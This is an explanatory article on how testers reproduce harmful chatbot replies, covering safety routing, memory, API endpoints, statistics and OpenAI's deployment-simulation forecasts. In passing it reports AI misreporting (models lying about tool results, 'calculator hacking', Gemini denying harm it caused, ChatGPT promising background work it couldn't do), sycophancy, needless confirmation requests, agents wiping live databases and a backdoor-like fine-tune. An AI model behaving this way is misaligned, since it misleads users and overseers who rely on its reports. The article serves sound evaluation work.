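Claude Code forgot things, wrote worse code and used up people's usage allowances, but Anthropic reported no harmful replies. The incident shows that a product can fail in ways its own maker can't reproduce, and the mechanism isn't specific to programming. It isn't evidence that lower effort or missing reasoning makes a consumer chatbot dangerous.

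Some evidence suggests that reasoning effort affects harmful behaviour. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI says that its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than its faster chat models and are harder to manipulate. Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash was much less sycophantic in Thinking mode than in Fast mode in the app, but that the two modes hardly differed through the API. Google may give the two modes different hidden instructions in the app, so the extra thinking may not be what caused the difference there.

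OpenAI has also changed ChatGPT's thinking time without changing the model. Besides lowering GPT-5.2's Extended setting by accident, it deliberately shortened the model's Standard and Light settings on 10 January 2026 and Standard again on 3 February. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a thinking time chosen on the website did not carry over to the phone app. The same question could therefore get different amounts of reasoning on a laptop and a phone.

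Lost history seems the most worrying of these mechanisms for a vulnerable user. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. For GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, the limit was 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus and 128,000 for Pro. An average-length student conversation in the study by Jain and colleagues would have fitted only in Pro's window. OpenAI doesn't explain on its page what the app leaves out or summarises when a conversation is too long.

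Suppose a user mentions early in a long chat that they have stopped taking their medication, and much later asks whether it's safe to drive all night. On the free plan, the first remark might no longer be in the model's context. An API test with the full transcript would include it, and could get a careful answer that the user never saw. Conversely, after an hour of mutual flattery, dropping the early messages might make the model more sensible, so a tester who restored them could find more sycophancy than the user did.

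### Routing sensitive conversations

OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5, mainly to send harder questions to a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router considered the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models and which replies they preferred. The router could therefore start sending the same message to a different model even if neither model had changed, and a tester who reworded the message could also change which model received it.

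On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon use the router for safety as well. If the system detected signs of acute distress, a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking would answer, whichever model the user had picked.

By 28 September the test was under way and the trigger sounded broader. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying the system might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided separately for each message, and any switch was temporary. One conversation could therefore contain replies from several models, and ChatGPT would name the active model only if the user asked.

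Users had already noticed the switching. The self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router* used technical data from ChatGPT to trace some of the switched messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The Decoder also reported that users had identified this model. Neither account establishes how it differed from the ordinary GPT-5.

On 3 October, OpenAI said that an updated GPT-5 Instant now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, so sensitive messages sent to other non-reasoning models would go to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model. A distressed person who had selected GPT-4o could have received an answer from a reasoning model in late September and from GPT-5 Instant a week later. In both cases, sending the message to GPT-4o through the API would have tested a model that hadn't written the reply.

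A router like this will probably also redirect many ordinary messages, because the messages it is meant to catch are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. Out of a million messages, it would correctly flag 450 of 500 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so roughly 96% of the redirected messages would be false alarms. OpenAI hasn't published the router's real error rates, but an investigator can't assume that the selected model answered just because the user's message looks harmless.

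OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the arrangement of October 2025 no longer existed in its original form. In August, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol so that one model gave Plus and Pro users both instant and more considered answers. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that moving to a higher effort should feel like the same model taking more time. GPT-6 kept this design in October, except for the Pro option, which uses a different model.

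OpenAI's newer approach to sensitive conversations relies more on training and extra context. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the model still failed. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contained mistakes.

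OpenAI may still reroute some sensitive messages. Its guide to ChatGPT's models from late November 2026 describes thinking levels and what happens at usage limits, but doesn't mention safety routing. The guide also isn't always reliable for reconstructing an incident. It lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say free users began to get GPT-6 Luna in October. A gradual rollout might explain the difference.

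Outsiders can't test ChatGPT's routing through the API, because developers name the model in each request, which bypasses ChatGPT's router. They can send the same message to each model that might have answered and compare the replies to see how much the choice of model matters, but this won't tell them which model the app used. An API call with only that message also provides no earlier conversations from which to produce a safety summary.

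The API offers only some of the models used in ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI said that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol tuned for everyday chats would be available only in ChatGPT's Chat, although the API offered a model called GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders can use an API name that tracks ChatGPT's Instant model to get something close to the current version, but this doesn't include the app's decisions about when to use that model.

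Claude also switches models in some conversations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a less capable model can take over when a safety classifier flags a message. If users turn switching off, the conversation pauses instead. An investigator can therefore rerun the conversation with switching off, a simple check that ChatGPT's safety router did not offer. If it pauses at the message in question, a different model may well have written the original reply.

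### One model through two API endpoints

Even when testers bypass the app, they have to choose which interface to use to reach the model. OpenAI offers an older one called Chat Completions and a newer one, the Responses API, which it released in 2025. Developers can use most models through either and would expect the same behaviour from both.

Soon after the Responses API appeared, researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model to write ungrammatically. The training seemed to have failed until they realised that OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, had switched to the Responses API by default. The model made grammatical errors in about 10% of its answers through the Responses API, compared with almost 90% through Chat Completions.

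The researchers suspected that the two interfaces label text differently before it reaches the model. Chat Completions used one label for all text, while the Responses API distinguished the user's text from the model's. If OpenAI converts these labels into different hidden markers, a model fine-tuned with the old markers might learn to write ungrammatically only when those markers are present. This would resemble a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when given a particular trigger. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

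The evidence for a general problem is weaker. The same researchers also tested models they had trained to behave badly in other ways. Some prompts got different answers through the two interfaces, but there was no clear overall difference in how badly the models behaved. Another developer reported that GPT-4o mini, without any fine-tuning, always answered one prompt with a bare rejection through the Responses API, but with detailed reasoning followed by a rejection through Chat Completions. The developer didn't publish the number of attempts, and other prompts in the same test didn't show the effect.

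The large gap came from one fine-tuned model in 2025, so current models may not differ this much between interfaces. But the choice of interface is easy to record and vary, and a tester who changes it halfway through an investigation could mistake the result for a change in the model. Some tests also send requests through an intermediary. Kirgis and colleagues reached OpenAI's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, so their API results depended on how OpenRouter handled the messages as well as on OpenAI.

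## Reproducing an incident one layer at a time

Any of these layers could have caused a harmful reply, or two or more may have caused it in combination. To find out which, a tester can rebuild the user's configuration as fully as possible, check that the behaviour returns, and then remove the layers one at a time. xAI did something similar when it traced Grok's antisemitic posts to three lines of instructions.

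The most systematic version of this method comes from research on agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as deleting files or sending payments. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned reports of 96 incidents into 108 repeatable tests. They treat each report as a causal claim. When a coding agent deleted a company's live database, for example, the report blamed the fact that the agent's development work shared that database. The researchers built one copy of the project in which running the tests would wipe the live data, and another in which the tests used a temporary database. If *h* is the harm and *H* the suspected cause, they estimate

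τ = Pr(*h* with *H* present) − Pr(*h* with *H* removed)

Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 without it. Across all the tests, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. In a chatbot incident, the suspected cause could be a saved memory or a personality setting.

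### Recording the incident

The tester should start by saving whatever could change. For the user with the savings plan, that means both sides of the conversation with the time of each message, the subscription plan and device, the selected model and thinking level, the personality setting, the custom instructions, and copies of the memories and any sources ChatGPT listed for the reply. If the company publishes its system prompts, the tester can add the one in use on the date of the conversation. Marking each item as seen, reported or guessed makes it harder to mistake a guess for a fact a month later.

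Incident reports also need checking. Wang, Alam and colleagues compared 253 incident records with the most detailed source they could find for each and corrected 76 of them, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name. A wrong date could lead the tester to use the wrong system prompt. The model's own account is also poor evidence. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

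A company can look for incidents before anyone complains. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT was responsible. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. In one, the user waited for hours while ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do.

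Before replaying anything, the tester should write down what counts as a recurrence. In this incident, it might be a reply that endorses resigning and spending the savings without naming a serious risk. Without a fixed rule, a grader who has seen the original reply may start to count any cheerful reply as a recurrence.

### Replaying it in the fullest copy

Outsiders who retype the user's messages in the app get all of its layers, but the model writes new replies, and by the tenth message the conversation may differ greatly from the original. Through the API, they can supply both sides of the original conversation word for word, but they have to imitate the app's layers. Both methods are worth trying. A company that has kept the exact input the model received can avoid this trade-off.

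The replay should include the user's objections and repetitions, even if they look like padding. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude and 9% of those without pushback. The pushback may not have caused the whole difference, since people may push back more in conversations that were already difficult, but removing it from the replay could remove what triggered the incident.

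Incident reports will usually leave gaps. Wang, Alam and colleagues filled theirs with neutral defaults, such as a generic system prompt, and labelled them as defaults. They added no rule, pressure or hint that the report didn't mention. With a chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be to write "be very supportive" into an imitation system prompt because the original reply was supportive. The behaviour would probably come back, but the tester's added instruction would have caused it.

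A single failed replay is weak evidence that an incident can't be reproduced. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) took 152 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had done something harmful while operating a computer, and reran each one five times with the same instruction. The harm recurred in 57.6% of runs, so a single replay would have missed it about 42% of the time. In 19 cases it never recurred. If every case had the same 57.6% rate, only about two would have gone five runs without harm, so some of these behaviours were evidently much rarer than others.

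If many replays don't show the behaviour, the tester needs to know whether the test could have detected it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, a model already known to show the behaviour. For the savings case, this could be an older model known for flattery, or the current one with a blunt instruction to endorse every plan. If the test still finds nothing, it is probably faulty.

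Wang, Alam and colleagues ran a similar check with a cheap model told to follow every instruction it saw. The check flagged 44 of the 51 tests in which none of the five main models had caused harm, but only 6 of the 55 tests that had reproduced the harm and had a control. The lack of harm in some tests may therefore reflect how the researchers built them, since even a model told to follow every instruction stops when the task gives it no reason to continue.

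### Removing layers singly and in pairs

Once the behaviour returns, the tester removes one layer, measures how often the behaviour occurs, puts the layer back and removes the next. This can go wrong when layers depend on each other.

Suppose the user's memory profile describes them as unhappy at work and dreaming of a bakery, and they have chosen the Friendly personality. The memory gives the model a reason to favour the plan, and the personality makes it reluctant to object. In this invented case, the model recklessly endorses the plan at these rates:

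| | Friendly personality | Default personality |
|---|---|---|
| **With memory** | 2% | 0.05% |
| **Without memory** | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A tester who starts with the bare model and adds one layer at a time will see no increase, because neither layer has any effect alone. A tester who starts with the full configuration will find that removing either layer cuts the rate by 1.95 points. The two cuts add up to 3.9 points, more than the whole rate, which is only possible if the layers depend on each other. Removing both supplies the last rate needed to calculate the joint effect:

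2 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.95 percentage points

The interaction between two layers is the rate with both, minus the two rates with only one layer, plus the rate with neither. It would be zero if the layers' separate effects added up.

Testing layers in pairs matters even more when either layer is enough to cause the behaviour. Suppose the user's custom instructions ask for encouragement, and the memory profile also notes that they like encouragement. If the tester removes one, the other still causes the behaviour and the rate stays at 2%. A tester who removed only one layer at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes. *PersonaForge* (2026) found this kind of overlap in prompts for simulated users. Removing the personality traits, the human flaws or the behaviour settings alone had little effect on most measures, although the components mattered collectively.

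Combined effects also appear in tests of real models. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with simulated users who varied across five psychological vulnerabilities and six aims. The models generally behaved well with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but less well when those users sought to depend on the chatbot or get help with a risky plan. Varying only the diagnosis or only the aim would not have revealed this.

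The same study shows how to test the effect of one message in a long conversation. The researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, then generated one new reply to the user's message before it and another to a calmer version of that message. The calmer version produced much less concerning replies. The researchers needed the new reply to the original message for comparison because they had picked out unusually bad replies, and a second attempt would often have been milder even with the same message.

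Seven layers (system prompt, personality, custom instructions, memory, earlier conversation, reasoning effort and tools) give 128 possible combinations. There are 7 ways to remove one layer and 21 ways to remove two. If the behaviour persists in all 28 cases, the tester can try removing larger groups.

Removing a layer should change nothing else. But taking out a long memory also shortens the input, and Jain and colleagues found that even unrelated text could make some models more sycophantic. A tester could instead replace the memory with neutral text of the same length, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did with suspicious text to deal with a similar problem.

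Published comparisons don't always isolate one layer. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model behaved appropriately in 69% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm through the API without a system prompt, and in 90% with the claude.ai prompt. But the API figure combines runs with thinking on and off, while the claude.ai figure includes only runs with thinking on. This difference could account for part of the 21-point gain.

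### How many trials it takes

For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in *n* trials at rate *r*, the chance of missing it every time, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, must be no more than 5%, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*)

That takes 149 trials at a rate of 2% and 5,990 at a rate of 0.05%. In the bakery example, a tester with the full configuration would probably see the behaviour within an afternoon of automated testing, while a tester whose setup lacked either the memory or the personality setting would need 40 times as many replies.

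The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no trial fails. If 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound is the value of *r* for which (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 trials would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* for *n* trials.

So if a behaviour never appears in 300 trials without a layer, the tester knows only that its rate in that configuration is probably below 1%. In the bakery example, the behaviour still occurs 0.05% of the time, and at that rate there is an 86% chance that it won't appear in any of the 300 trials.

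The tester also has to compare the failure rates with and without the layer. Suppose the full configuration fails in 6 of 300 trials, and the configuration without memory fails in none of 300. If memory made no difference, all six failures would occur in the full-configuration trials by chance about 1.5% of the time. This is decent evidence for one comparison, but a tester who makes 28 comparisons should expect an occasional false positive and rerun the promising ones. Wang, Alam and colleagues reran 15 of their tests 30 times each with one model. Every test that had produced harm did so again, and none of the others did.

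Partial effects take many more trials to detect. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,700 trials on each side of the comparison. A tester with a few hundred trials can find the layer that switches a behaviour on, but will often miss one that doubles the behaviour's rate.

These numbers assume that the trials are independent. If someone sends a hundred messages in one conversation and adapts each to the last reply, Kaur counts that as a single trial. Similar prompts also provide less information than their number suggests. If there are *m* trials for each prompt and their results have a correlation of *ρ*, a common correction divides the total by

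1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

If a tester replays 12 versions of the savings conversation 25 times each and the correlation is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 trials then count as about 88 independent trials, and the upper bound after a run with no failures is about 3.4%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Replaying a single conversation 300 times avoids the correction, but the 1% bound then applies only to that conversation.

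Running the full configuration and all 28 removals 300 times each takes 8,700 replies. A script can collect them through the API, but collecting them by hand at two minutes per reply would take 290 hours. Outsiders will probably have to do most of the search through the API and check only the decisive comparisons in the app.

### Interpreting the result

The table shows what each result of the layered test suggests about the three possible reasons why a bare test missed the behaviour.

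| Result | Missing trigger | Too rare | Changed since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in the full copy, stops when a layer is removed | Likely, and the layer is known | Possible at a much lower rate without the layer | Not needed to explain the result |
| Returns at similar rates in the full copy and the bare API | Unlikely | Likely: the first test was too small | Not needed to explain the result |
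| Absent with the current model or prompt, returns with the old one | Unlikely to be the whole explanation | Unlikely if both runs were long | Likely |
| Returns in the user's account, absent from the API copy | Likely, but the layer is unknown | Possible if the API run was short | Possible if the versions differ |
| Absent everywhere | Possible | Possible below the upper bound | Possible |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, and Wang, Alam and colleagues had 51 such cases after their main runs. They read the transcripts to see what had prevented the harm, then tried older or weaker models or corrected the test. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 cases without any change to the test. Another 16 cases reproduced after the researchers changed the test, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail that the incident report had left out. In four of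 the original incidents, the app displayed images in the model's replies, which let an attacker receive private data without the user clicking anything. A test that checked only the text of the reply would have left out the image display that exposed the data.

Twelve cases never reproduced. In seven, the report described the harmful command but included little detail about the session that led to it. In the other five, no model took the reported step.

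The 23 successful reproductions with older or weaker models are limited evidence of progress, because reports often didn't name the model involved and the researchers couldn't always test its successor. A small model's failure shows that the situation can cause harm, but the product in the incident may not have improved since.

### Continuing an older model's conversation

When the original model is no longer available, a tester can give the transcript to a new model and have it write the next reply. Anthropic calls this "prefilling" and has used it with real conversations that users shared through Claude's feedback button. The new model treats the older model's replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing direction harder.

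The table shows results for the Claude 4.5 models and the earlier Opus 4.1. For comparison, it also shows results from a separate test in which the model handled simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm from the start.

| | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, continued: appropriate response | 91% | 73% | — | 36% |
| Suicide and self-harm, from the start: appropriate response | 86% | 78% | 90% | 56% |
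| Sycophancy, continued: appropriate course correction | 10% | 16.5% | 37% | — |

The continuation test measures whether a new model can recover after an older, sometimes less careful model has taken the conversation somewhere worrying. The new model might never have written the older model's replies. If *g* is the chance that a conversation with the new model goes wrong, and *f* is the chance that the model then fails to recover, the share of conversations that go wrong and stay wrong is *g* × *f*. The test gives information only about *f*.

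In the suicide and self-harm test, *f* was 9% for Opus 4.5 and 27% for Sonnet 4.5. If, for illustration, conversations went wrong once in 1,000 with Opus and once in 10,000 with Sonnet, Opus would leave 9 in 100,000 conversations uncorrected and Sonnet 2.7, even though Opus is much better at recovering. This calculation also assumes that a model recovers from its own mistakes as well as it does from an older model's, which nobody has shown.

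Anthropic tested the models for sycophancy on a broad set of older conversations and didn't select those with bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. The 10% for Opus 4.5 therefore doesn't mean that it was sycophantic in the other 90%. In simulated conversations that the models handled from the start, all three 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. Anthropic still saw plenty of room for improvement and attributed part of the pattern to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which some users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5.

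A later version of the test, published in April 2026, used only conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic separately ran an automated grader on a sample of real conversations to estimate how often they go wrong in ordinary use. The grader found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that asked for personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. These figures are much closer to an incidence rate than the test results are, although they depend on the grader's judgement.

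It makes sense to run both kinds of test on a single incident. Continuing the transcript shows whether today's model would have helped the user at that point, and starting again from the user's first message shows whether the conversation would have reached that point with today's model.

The tester also needs to record the exact version of the model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 says the company first published a score of 70% for Opus 4.5 on the suicide and self-harm continuation test, then corrected it because the score came from an earlier version of the model. The scores for the two versions of Opus 4.5 differed by 21 points, more than the published gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

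### When only part can be rebuilt

Often the app has rewritten the original memory or the user has deleted it. Testers can use sock puppet accounts with invented memories instead, but a single invented memory is a poor substitute. It would be better to write perhaps 20 that are consistent with the transcript and test them all. If three trigger the behaviour, the tester knows that memories of that kind can cause it, but not whether the user had one.

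The invented memories should differ in form as well as content. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) shows several memory systems retrieving different text about the same person. Some returned short, dated records, while others returned descriptions of recurring themes, such as finding calm in nature. Details that look harmless can matter too. In another example, a user asked how to alter a kiln to destroy identifying marks. The model refused without memory, but a version with memory treated the request as a creative project, probably because of the user's hobbies. A tester who reconstructed only the worrying parts of the user's history would have left out the hobbies that probably caused the response.

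Privacy is harder to work around, because the conversations that matter most often contain medical details, and people who have been through a crisis may not want strangers replaying it. OpenAI's search for bad replies covers only users whose settings allow it, and Anthropic's continuation tests depend on people choosing to send feedback. Stanford researchers who study delusions linked to chatbots want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases through secure repositories. Removing names probably won't affect most tests, but rewriting the user's messages can change the rate of bad replies. If the company can run both versions privately, it can publish the rewritten one and report how far its rate differs from the original's.

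If the model has been retired, outsiders may never be able to establish what caused the incident. They can still test its successor, which is what matters to people using the app today, but good behavior from the successor wouldn't cast doubt on the original report.

A complete transcript can also seem to include everything that shaped a response when it doesn't. In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone asked about a shared conversation in which ChatGPT had reportedly insulted a user in racist terms while debugging code, then denied it. Someone replied that the shared page would display a notice if custom instructions were in use, and this page had none. If that was right, it ruled out one layer, but the transcript still couldn't show whether a memory had played a part.

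If a partial copy reproduces the behaviour, its contents are enough to cause that behaviour in the tested model. Something else may have caused it for the user. A layer that makes no difference in the partial copy might also have mattered in combination with something the copy lacks.

When a partial copy produces no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate applies only to that copy. Wang, Alam and colleagues say that a failed replication doesn't show that a report is false. They also had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the same records without seeing the versions they had built. The two sets produced harm at almost the same rate, 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33, but agreed on only 6 of the 11 incidents. For a serious incident, a second tester should therefore rebuild the configuration independently.

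For the savings conversation, a tester might fairly report that the current model produced no reckless endorsements in 300 replies to the original transcript, with the user's custom instructions restored, an invented memory and no app system prompt. That would put the rate in this configuration below about 1%. It wouldn't show how the model responds with the user's real memory and the app's system prompt.

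## Replaying real conversations to test a new model

Rebuilding an incident tests one conversation, and only after somebody has complained about it. A company can also take a large sample of its users' ordinary conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and count the bad ones. OpenAI calls this Deployment Simulation, and published its main study of the method in June 2026. Because the conversations come from the app, the method restores the conversation itself, but it's much less clear that it restores the other product layers that API tests leave out.

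### Hard prompts and ordinary ones

OpenAI was already using real conversations in its tests. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of multi-turn conversations that resemble real use. Recent models had scored almost perfectly on the older test, so it no longer showed small changes. OpenAI made the new set difficult on purpose. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI built it around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies, and the error rates don't represent average use.

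A set like this can show whether a new model handles known problems better than the old one, but it is a poor guide to how often problems occur. GPT-5.4 Thinking gave unsafe replies to 21.0% of the hard prompts about harassment and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in ChatGPT, disallowed sexual content was more common than harassment, appearing in 110 replies per 100,000 compared with 63. A few unrepresentative prompts can also distort a score. GPT-5.5's score on hate fell to 86.8% from the 94.3% of its predecessor, but OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

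In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described production evaluations, an early form of replay that used representative conversations instead of hard ones. They found it could predict whether a behaviour was about to become much more common. OpenAI then included replay estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and called the method experimental. The June study tested how accurate such forecasts are.

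### How the replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each one they keep the conversation prefix and delete everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply in an environment that imitates ChatGPT.
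3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze a grader, a set of instructions for a model that labels replies, for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results with the forecasts.

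For the user with the savings plan, the replay would keep all forty increasingly enthusiastic messages and replace GPT-5.2's answer to "Good plan?" with one from GPT-5.4. Someone writing test prompts by hand would probably not invent those forty messages. The replay can also expose behaviour that no earlier model had shown, because the new model writes the final reply.

The study covers the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. Roughly 700,000 of them are with GPT-5.4. The graders check for 20 categories of behaviour: eleven kinds of disallowed content, such as help with self-harm, and nine kinds of what OpenAI calls misalignment, such as lying about a tool's results.

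Sycophancy isn't among the 20. One grader checks for replies that reinforce delusions and another for replies that encourage emotional reliance on the chatbot, but neither would flag a reply that called a silly business idea genius. If OpenAI had run this replay on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, it would have had to rely on the audit in step 3 to catch the flattery.

The researchers made all their forecasts for GPT-5.4 blind, but only some of them before the release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026. After the release, they improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

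### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with the hard prompts for nine categories of disallowed content across the three upgrades between the four models, which gives 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

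The difference between 12 and 7 comes from five cases in two categories. Three are in extremism, where every model passed all the hard prompts, so the test wrongly predicted no change each time. The other two are in violent wrongdoing. A test that every model passes can't predict an increase, but these five cases are a narrow basis for a general claim about hard prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the resulting 92% as if it applied to all 20 categories, but the figure for large changes across all 20 is 84%.

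Forecasting the rate itself is more ambitious. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three upgrades, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

That sounds good, but rates often change little from one model to the next, and anyone can forecast that the new model will behave like the old one. Williams and colleagues used this as a baseline for GPT-5.4. For a forecast rate *p*, with *K* bad replies among *N*, the score is

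−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

which is lower when the forecast makes the real count less surprising. The replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the baseline's (*p* = 0.66 in a test of whether the replay was better). There was therefore no evidence of an overall gain over assuming that nothing would change.

The table shows some of the forecasts behind that result.

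| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

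The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the replay predicted that increase almost exactly. Its forecast for fabricated facts was bad enough to offset this success in the average score. The scoring rule gives a lot of weight to common behaviours, so a few categories largely decide the average. Without fabricated facts, the replay would have had the better average score.

The replay came closer to the real rate than the baseline did in 8 of the 11 categories where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This grouping makes the replay look a little better than it is, because the baseline forecasts no change and so must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. A company also can't know before the release which group a category will fall into.

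The result for emotional reliance is the most worrying for anyone concerned with vulnerable users. The replay predicted that the rate would fall slightly, but it rose to two and a half times its previous level. Williams and colleagues offer no specific explanation for this error.

They also converted the hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The replay's forecast was closer to the actual rate in 6 of 9 categories. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt and the line gave a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the replay forecast 12.0. The actual rate was 11.4. The replay's overall advantage was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates.

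### Why the largest forecasts failed

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't behave like ChatGPT, or because people's conversations change. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own conversations after the release. Write *r*(5.4) for the real rate, and *r*(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from conversations with GPT-5.2. Then

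*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)]

The left-hand side is the full error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the environment error, which compares the same model on the same kind of conversations inside and outside the replay. Apart from chance, any difference comes from the replay. The last factor is the prefix error, which comes from using old conversations in place of new ones. The two errors can cancel, so the forecast will be exactly right if the environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it.

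In the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the environment. With a perfect environment, using old conversations would still have left forecasts off by a factor of up to about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. The forecast for emotional reliance was too low by a factor of three, so old conversations could explain most of that error.

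In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. How often this happens may well depend on details of the tool and how the app runs the model. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI considers this good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will change.

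The environment error also comes closest to directly measuring how much accuracy a test loses by running outside the app, because it holds the model and the conversations fixed. OpenAI had the model, the conversations and its own documentation, and still underestimated one behaviour by a factor of at least eight, so an outsider with an approximate system prompt has little reason to expect a better estimate.

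The real rates also changed over time. In the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the biggest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly figures reflect changes in both what people asked and the product. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations, which should reduce the prefix error but won't help with a system prompt that OpenAI rewrites a month after the launch.

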